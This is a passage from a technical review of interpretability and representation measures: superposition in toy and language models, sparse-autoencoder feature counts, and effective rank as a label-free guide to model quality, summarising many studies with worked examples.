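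Feature i can have a dimensionality D_i^e close to 1 in an expert e that rarely receives it, and its reconstruction on other inputs depends on the other experts. Weighting each D_i^e by how often expert e is selected when feature i is active would give a fairer summary. Chaudhari and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to large language models, where the feature distribution is unknown.

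### Tokens in place of features

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used tokens as features. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and predicts. The model's output layer has one weight vector W_i per token, and the inner product of W_i with the final hidden vector determines the probability the model assigns to that token coming next. A typical model has more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, which forces many of these vectors to overlap.

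Liu and colleagues first studied how overlap affects the loss in a tied ReLU autoencoder. They gave the features different frequencies, with the i-th most common feature active in proportion to 1/i^α, and controlled superposition through weight decay. Strong weight decay shrank the vectors of rarer features to nearly zero, leaving about m represented features. Weak or negative weight decay kept all the features. (The negative version pushes every vector towards length 1.)

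When superposition was weak, the loss was roughly proportional to the combined frequency of the ignored features. If α is greater than 1, the loss falls with width m as 1/m^(α−1) under ideal conditions. With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

When superposition was strong, the loss fell approximately as 1/m, where m is the width. In this case the error comes mainly from interference, which grows with the squared overlaps (W_i · W_j)². For random unit vectors, the squared overlaps average 1/m, so doubling the width halves them. The ReLU and the offsets remove some of the error without changing how it scales with width.

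Liu and colleagues tested this with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Three very different frequency distributions gave exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, where 1 means the loss is proportional to 1/m. The loss fell faster when the frequencies were extremely uneven. Networks with strong superposition also had much lower losses than those with weak superposition, so in this setting low dimensionality was associated with better performance.

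They then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they scaled the token vectors to length 1 and averaged the squared cosine over all pairs. The averages were noisy but roughly followed 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04.

An average overlap of 1/m is not by itself a sign of learned structure, because random vectors have it too. Nor can the average be much lower. For n unit vectors, the minimum is

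(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. The loss is more informative, but wider language models usually also have more layers. In the models that Liu and colleagues examined, the number of parameters grew roughly as m^2.5, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of width. They acknowledge that the intermediate layers contribute to the loss and that treating tokens as features is a simplification.

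### What a score per token would add

The average squared overlap is closely related to dimensionality. If q_i is the average squared cosine between token i and the other n − 1 tokens, then for unit vectors

1/D_i = 1 + (n − 1)q_i

Averaging over all the tokens gives the participation ratio of the whole set:

PR = n / (1 + (n − 1)q)

where q is the overall average that Liu and colleagues measured. With 50,000 tokens, 1,000 dimensions and q = 1/1,000, a typical token scores about 0.02 and the participation ratio is about 980.

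The individual scores would show which tokens are crowded together. If 100 of these tokens, perhaps variants of the same word, pointed in the same direction, each would score about 0.007, a third of the typical value, but the overall average q would rise by only 0.4%. Scores calculated from the original vectors would also reflect the vectors' lengths, which do not affect the cosines.

The average token vector would first need to be subtracted from each token's weight vector, because D_i otherwise depends on a shared component that has no effect on the model's predictions. Adding the same vector c to every token's weight vector changes every token's score by c · h, and a language model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. But the addition does change the overlaps between the vectors. If a common component makes up 10% of each vector's squared length, a typical D_i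 in the example drops from 0.02 to below 0.002.

The output layer contains only the directions the model uses to predict tokens. It has no separate vector for a property such as "this sentence is sarcastic", which could influence many predictions. Researchers have to estimate directions for such properties from the model's internal activations.

### Learning a dictionary from activations

A sparse autoencoder estimates these directions by learning to rebuild a layer's hidden vectors from a larger set of vectors, called a dictionary. In the version that Bereska and colleagues trained, a hidden vector h with m entries becomes a longer vector z with K entries, which then gives a reconstruction of h:

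z = ReLU(Vh + b),  h′ = Vᵀz

Each row of V is a dictionary direction, and the corresponding entry of z states how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises

‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises total activation, so the autoencoder learns to describe each hidden vector with few directions. Its shape is roughly the reverse of the toy autoencoder's, with a wide layer between two narrow ones. Researchers hope the dictionary will recover any sparse features that the network stores along overlapping directions.

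Bereska and colleagues ran many inputs through the network and calculated each dictionary entry's share p_i of the total activation. They then counted the "effective features" as

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If K entries share the activation equally, F is K. If one entry accounts for all the activation, F is 1. They divide F by the number of neurons, m, to measure superposition, and interpret values above 1 as superposition.

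The participation ratio is a closely related count. Both belong to a family known in ecology as Hill numbers, which estimate the effective number of species in a population:

(Σ_i p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

q is the order of the count. Order 0 counts every nonzero share equally. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches F. Order 2 gives 1/Σp_i², the participation ratio of the shares. Higher orders give less weight to small shares. For four entries with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the counts at orders 0, 1 and 2 are 4, 2.56 and 1.92.

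The choice of list matters more than the order. Researchers usually calculate the participation ratio from the eigenvalues of the hidden vectors' covariance matrix. For a layer with m neurons, at most m eigenvalues are nonzero, so the count cannot exceed m at any order. A dictionary's count can exceed m because the dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has neurons.

However, F does not measure the angles between feature directions. Two equally active features give F = 2 whether their directions are orthogonal, with scores of 1, or opposite, with scores of 1/2. If F is greater than m and the dictionary entries are real, separate features, some directions must overlap. But a lower F doesn't rule out overlap. Bereska and colleagues mention a network with 1,000 features, most of them rarely active, where F is only 50. In a layer of 100 neurons, F/m would be 0.5, although 1,000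 directions cannot all be orthogonal in 100 dimensions.

### What the count shows in practice

To check the method against known features, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, at different levels of sparsity. They fitted a dictionary of 40 entries to each, and the resulting measure had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the toy weights. Applying ‖W‖²_F / m to the dictionary's weights failed, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where they expected 1 to 4.

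Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced the count by up to 50% in small networks that computed parities of groups of bits. Earlier work by Marshall and Kirchner found that dropout makes neurons respond to more features, because the network encodes each feature redundantly across several neurons. Bereska and colleagues suggest that this redundancy leaves room for fewer features. If so, dropout makes each neuron mix more features while the layer as a whole represents fewer.

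Bereska's team compressed the hidden representations of networks that sorted or reversed short sequences, starting from 45 dimensions. These networks behaved differently from the toy autoencoders. The feature count settled at about 10 for sorting and 12 for reversal. When the number of dimensions fell below these values, the feature count fell with it and performance eventually collapsed, probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so overlapping directions would constantly interfere.

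In the language model Pythia-70M, the effective count was highest in an early feedforward layer, declined in the middle layers and rose again before the end. The layers have 512 dimensions, and the dictionaries, trained earlier by other researchers, have 32,768 entries. In the layer with the highest count, about 21,000 entries were active at least once. The paper gives two figures for the effective count in that layer, 5,600 in the text (about 11 per dimension) and 10,000 in a caption (about 20 per dimension).

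The count also fell sharply during grokking, when a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to generalise. The network was learning addition modulo 53, and the timing suggests that it replaced many memorised associations with a more compact rule. Unlike in the staircase experiments, a measure changed just as the learned features became more useful. But the result comes from a single random seed, and the experiment had no shuffled-label control.

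Bereska and colleagues also tested Elhage and colleagues' idea that overlapping features make networks vulnerable to small, harmful changes in the input. If so, adversarial training, which trains a network on such altered inputs, should reduce superposition. But the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In the image classifier ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in deep layers rose as much as fourfold.

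Adversarial training can thus make a network more robust while increasing its number of effective features, which is evidence against a simple link between the number of features and vulnerability. It is weaker evidence about whether features overlap, because if the count in a layer of 512 neurons rises from 100 to 200, all 200 directions could still be orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues found less superposition after adversarial training, but their autoencoder had far more features than dimensions, which makes it similar to the narrow networks in these experiments.

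### How far the dictionary determines the result

The count depends on how the dictionary was trained. Bereska and colleagues trained dictionaries from half to 16 times the width of a 64-neuron layer. With λ at 0.1 or above, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ = 0.01, it kept growing, because larger dictionaries split single features into several narrower ones. With λ = 10, the penalty suppressed most features. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only counts obtained with the same settings.

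A comparison can be unfair even with identical settings. If all the hidden vectors become ten times as long, the reconstruction error for a given dictionary grows 100-fold but the penalty only tenfold, so the same λ is effectively ten times weaker. Two ReLU networks that compute the same function can have hidden vectors of different scales, so their counts could differ too. Scaling the hidden vectors to a standard size before training the dictionary would avoid this.

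Dictionary directions can also replace the W_i in the formula for D_i, but the dictionary's size then largely determines the average. The scores add up to at most m, so in a dictionary with K entries they average at most m/K. For the Pythia-70M dictionaries, this limit is 512/32,768 = 1/64, or 0.0156. Random unit vectors average 0.0154, almost the same. Doubling the dictionary's size would halve the limit without changing the language model.

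If a larger dictionary splits one direction into several nearly identical ones, they lower one another's scores, as copies of a neuron do. The split also raises F, so superposition appears to increase by both measures when only the dictionary has changed. Dictionary entries that are never active also lower the scores of the directions they overlap. Multiplying each direction by its typical activation would remove the influence of these inactive entries, and random directions with the same lengths would provide a baseline.

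A dictionary that scores well on the usual tests may also have unreliable directions. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. D_i depends entirely on the directions, so trusting it requires stronger evidence than these evaluations provide.

### Neurons with one main job

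Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feedforward layers are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide. They used these neurons to trace how a model produces its outputs. If individual neurons are already meaningful, researchers might not need a separate dictionary of features.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Roughly 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, according to IBTimes UK. Cammarata calls this audit preliminary. Cammarata also examined a random sample of 500 neurons from the older model GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% had one main meaning. In a 2023 project, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons, according to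 Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports both figures. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* against reading the results as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

Even if a neuron has one main role, the feature it represents may not have a dimension to itself. One reason is that a neuron has two poles, so its positive values can represent one feature and its negative values an unrelated one. Each pole then has a single role, but if neither feature involves any other neuron, the two form an antipodal pair, and each has a dimensionality of 1/2.

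Many small components can lower the score too. Suppose a neuron represents one feature with a vector of length 1, and 100 other features each have a component of 0.1 along the same axis. Together, the other features add 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the denominator, so the main feature's score is also only 1/2.

The neurons' outputs must share dimensions, because each feedforward layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons that write to the same 1,600-dimensional space. If we treat each neuron's outgoing weights as a feature vector, the scores in a layer average at most 1,600/6,400 = 1/4, even if every neuron has a clear function. All 48 layers write to the same space, so scoring their 307,200 neurons together lowers this limit to 1/192.

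Clear neurons would still help with deciding what the features are, which is the hardest part of the calculation. A well-known mixed neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour they share. If "cat face" and "car front" are two features represented only by this neuron, with equal strength, each has a feature dimensionality of 1/2. If the neuron instead represents one feature, "pointed contour", that feature has a dimensionality of 1, although the network's weights are the same.

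## Effective rank and the usefulness of representations

Counting "cat face" and "car front" as one feature or two changes their dimensionality but not the hidden vectors themselves. Effective rank avoids the choice by scoring the hidden vectors as a whole. Take a matrix with one hidden vector per row and let σ_1, σ_2, … be its singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. With p_k = σ_k / Σσ as each one's share of the total,

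effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

Bereska and colleagues apply the same formula to the activations of dictionary entries. Like the participation ratio, effective rank equals D when D values are equal and the rest are zero, but it gives more weight to directions with little variance. For eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the participation ratio is 1.02 and the effective rank is 1.36. Some researchers use the eigenvalues themselves in the entropy formula, which gives 1.06, so published effective ranks are not always comparable.

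### Choosing image models without labels

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed effective rank as a way to judge self-supervised image models. These models learn from unlabelled images, typically by producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. Their training loss is a poor guide to how useful those outputs will be, so researchers usually compare models by training a linear classifier on each one's outputs, which requires labelled images. Effective rank, called RankMe when used this way, needs no labels.

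Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All the models had the same main network, a ResNet-50, but the team used five training methods and varied the learning rate, weight decay and loss settings. They computed effective rank on the outputs of the projector, a small network that researchers add on top of the main one for training and then discard. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and ten other datasets.

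Within a method, models with a higher effective rank generally had higher accuracy. For nine settings, such as the learning rate of one method, the team compared the value that gave the highest effective rank with the value that ImageNet labels would have selected. In measurements on the projector's outputs, choosing by effective rank instead of labels lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on average and 1.3 at most. Averaged over the other ten datasets, the results ranged from 1.7 points better to 3.0 points worse. Choosing by α-ReQ, a rival measure of how quickly the eigenvalues decay, lowered ImageNet accuracy by up to 23.5 points.

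But a high effective rank did not guarantee high accuracy. Some degenerate models had full rank and performed poorly, and on a dataset of car photographs the best models of one method did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues therefore call a high rank a necessary condition for good performance, and recommend comparing only models trained with the same method. For speech models, *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) reports that earlier work found a version of effective rank that correlates well with performance on later tasks.

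### Why collapse matters

Self-supervised training can fail through dimensional collapse, in which the outputs vary along only a few directions. This limits every linear readout, whatever the task. If the hidden vectors span R dimensions around their mean, the predictions of a linear readout can't span more than R dimensions around theirs. The labels of C equally common classes, written as a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, spread evenly over C − 1 dimensions. A readout must therefore leave at least this share of their variance unexplained:

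(C − 1 − R) / (C − 1)

With 1,000 classes and R = 100, the share is 90%. With ten classes, nine dimensions are enough to bring the limit down to zero. (The limit applies to squared error. A linear classifier can separate 1,000 classes in a plane if their hidden vectors form a polygon, but only by relying on very small differences.)

The participation ratio can detect collapse too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares language models that differ only in their random seed, using one table of 768-dimensional token vectors per layer. Averaged over the first five layers, the participation ratio was 98 to 107 for the five models that trained successfully and 30 to 46 for those the study excluded as failures.

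Individual dimensionalities are less suited to this purpose, because a score of 1/2 can belong to a feature in a collapsed layer or to a feature in an antipodal pair in a layer that uses all its dimensions. Their sum is more informative because it cannot exceed the rank.

Collapse is less harmful when a network has only one task. The staircase network predicts a single number, so its last hidden layer could collapse to a line and still contain all the information needed to predict it. The layer would then have an effective rank of 1 while the network had an almost perfect test score. Effective rank is therefore a more plausible guide to how many different tasks a representation can be used for than to how well it works for the task it was trained on.

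### Comparing models of different designs

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) ran a much broader test in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, covering 260 image models and six main datasets. They fitted a linear classifier to each model's final features and calculated rank correlations between the classifier's test accuracy and several measures. The table gives the range of correlations over the six datasets.

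| Models | Effective rank | Effective rank divided by width |
|---|---|---|
| All 260 | 0.09 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.01 |
| ConvNeXT (52) | 0.36 to 0.82 | −0.39 to 0.39 |
| RegNet (63) | 0.70 to 0.94 | −0.83 to 0.12 |
| ResNet (64) | 0.55 to 0.84 | −0.77 to 0.14 |
| Vision Transformer (55) | 0.18 to 0.65 | −0.39 to 0.11 |
| Supervised training (209) | 0.18 to 0.52 | −0.59 to −0.15 |
| Self-supervised training (32) | −0.18 to 0.62 | 0.00 to 0.61 |

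Effective rank appears to predict accuracy well within each family of networks, but dividing it by the number of dimensions removes most of the positive correlations and reverses several. This is probably because the larger models in a family are both wider and more accurate, so width alone would predict much of the accuracy.

*IdEst* (2026) gives an example of the same problem. Two versions of the image model DINOv3 have similar ImageNet accuracy, but the larger one is a clear outlier in effective rank because its output has more dimensions.

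Garrido's team proposed the measure for self-supervised models, yet only two of these models' six correlations with effective rank were statistically significant. This does not directly refute the team's proposal, because Arputharaj and colleagues mixed training methods and had to use the main network's outputs, as publicly released models rarely include the projector.

The most consistent predictor of accuracy in their study was intrinsic dimension, which they estimated from the distances between each hidden vector and its two nearest neighbours. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the vectors locally. A curve that winds through 100 directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although its effective rank can be close to 100. The correlation with accuracy was negative on all six datasets, ranging from −0.18 to −0.76. Models with fewer intrinsic dimensions therefore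 tended to do better, so whether more dimensions are better depends on which kind of dimension is measured.

### Language models

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models to separate the effect of effective rank from that of the training settings. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding the token vectors. They measured the effective rank of the output matrix, which contains the token vectors that Liu and colleagues examined.

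Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, the effective rank varied by a factor of two. Increasing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) consistently raised the rank, but the loss first fell and then rose. Weak weight decay lowered the rank, yet the smallest models performed best with it. The correlation may therefore arise because some training settings happen to affect both rank and loss.

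Earlier studies attributed a late rise in the loss of small Pythia models to low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model of closely matched design with a small batch size, and its effective rank became very low without a late rise in loss. However, storing the weights at lower precision did the most damage to the models with the lowest effective rank. The effective rank of the final layer's hidden vectors varied little between models, so it was no better a guide to performance than that of the output matrix.

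Effective rank can even correlate negatively with accuracy. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal et al., 2025) followed Pythia and OLMo-2 models through training, computing effective rank from the eigenvalues of the final layer's hidden vectors. The rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. Across each model's saved versions, its correlation with accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was between −0.62 and −0.89. Accuracy also rises simply because training continues, so these correlations don't show that a lower rank causes better answers.

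In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested which directions the models need to answer these questions. Removing the ten directions with the largest variance changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy from 84–97% to 16–23%, no better than guessing among four options. The participation ratio depends heavily on the ten largest eigenvalues, but the corresponding directions were neither necessary nor sufficient for this task.

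The same team found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter model. After this training, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

Larger models can also have a higher effective rank but perform worse. In *When Less is More* (2026), language models compress a long text into a small number of vectors. The vectors from Qwen3-8B had an effective rank of 1,134, compared with 1,067 for the smaller Qwen3-4B, but the larger model scored lower at reconstructing the text (0.842 against 0.862) and at answering questions about it (0.729 against 0.823).

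### Equal scores with different contents

These mixed results are possible because the eigenvalues do not show what varies along each direction. Suppose an object's size, colour and position vary independently across images, and two networks each represent these properties along separate axes. The table lists the variance along each axis.

| Network | Size | Colour | Position | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
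|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6²/18 = 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6²/18 = 2 | 2.83 |

The participation ratios are equal, and a linear readout can recover size from either network but position only from network B. Effective rank gives B the higher score, which happens to be right for position. If the second and third axes of B contained noise instead of colour and position, neither score would change, but only A would be useful for predicting colour.

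Complete neural collapse also produces equal scores for true and shuffled labels. With ten equally common classes, the covariance matrix of the hidden vectors has nine equal nonzero eigenvalues, so both measures give 9 whether or not the labels are shuffled. In this case they fail the shuffled-label control, as sample dimensionality does.

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) reports a case in which effective rank rose while a network lost useful information. The network learned without labels from artificial images generated from three known quantities. At each stage, Kakati measured how well a linear readout could recover these quantities from the hidden vectors. In nine of ten runs with the standard settings, recovery improved, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak. Nearly every decline affected the same combination of the three quantities, while other combinations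 remained easy to recover.

The training loss kept falling during these declines, and effective rank kept rising. In every declining run, the version with the highest effective rank came from the start of the decline or later. Choosing that version lowered the share of variance that the readout explained by a median of 0.21, as much as taking the final version did. Even with the average hidden vector subtracted, effective rank still rose in 11 of the 13 runs that Kakati checked. The experiment used small networks and one image generator, and a network trained to fill in missing parts of the same images showed no decline, so it is unclear how common such declines are.

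*When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) reports a related mismatch in actual classifiers. It compares combining the hidden features of several networks with combining only their predictions. A larger difference in participation ratio between the features and the predictions did not always come with a larger benefit from using the features.

### What narrow networks miss

Comparing the features of two networks directly can reveal differences that a count of dimensions cannot. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, asked whether many narrow networks together learn what one wide network learns. They trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, and a small Transformer on pairs of sentences, along with narrower versions of each. Features here are the activations of neurons in the last hidden layer.

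To make the comparison fair, they joined the features of enough independently trained narrow networks to match the wide network's number of parameters. At one sixteenth of the width, this took 254 ResNets, which together had about 16 times as many features as the wide one. They then fitted each feature of the wide network as a linear combination of the joined features. The feature span error is the average of 1 − R², the share of variance each fit leaves unexplained.

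| ResNets supplying the features | Feature span error | Test accuracy of one such network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 other wide network | 2.4% | 95.3% |
| 4 at half width | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| 16 at a quarter | 3.3% | 92.7% |
| 64 at an eighth | 9.7% | 89.3% |
| 254 at a sixteenth | 18.9% | 84.3% |

The first row is the baseline, since even two wide networks with different starting weights do not learn identical features. Half-width networks matched this baseline, but much narrower ones missed a substantial part of the wide network's features despite having many more features. The wide network could not fully reproduce the features of the narrowest networks either. With random, untrained weights, the joined narrow networks reproduced the wide network's features well, so the difference comes from training.

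Linear classifiers trained on the joined features were less accurate than those trained on the wide network's features, and the gap grew as the networks became narrower. Duzgun and colleagues then isolated the residuals, the part of each set of features that the other set could not reproduce. Adding the wide network's residuals to the joined narrow features raised accuracy, whereas adding the narrow networks' residuals to the wide features did not. When the narrow networks were one sixteenth as wide, a classifier using only the wide ResNet's residuals reached 53.5% accuracy on the ten classes, compared with 17.8% for the narrow networks' residuals. Each set had directions that the other lacked, but mainly the wide network's extra directions helped with the task.

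Part of the difference may come from poor fitting rather than from width itself. The narrowest ResNets classified 86.8% of their training images correctly. ResNets with a quarter of the full width classified 99.8% correctly, and their feature span error was close to the baseline.

An artificial task suggests one way in which extra width can help. Each input contains five independent signs s_1 to s_5, each +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of

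s_1 + s_2 + s_3s_4s_5

A network that uses only s_1 and s_2 can reach 75% accuracy, because the two signs determine the label when they agree, and the network can do no better than chance when they differ. Improving on this requires all three of the other signs, because their product is independent of any two of them. Networks with 100 neurons in the first layer averaged 74.1% on new inputs, while those with 10,000 or more reached 100%.

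The wide networks started with many neurons that responded to each sign, while the narrow ones had only a few. In the narrow networks, weight decay switched off the neurons for s_3, s_4 and s_5 before the networks had learned to use the product. Joining 300 narrow networks did not recover the missing signs, because none of them had learned those signs.
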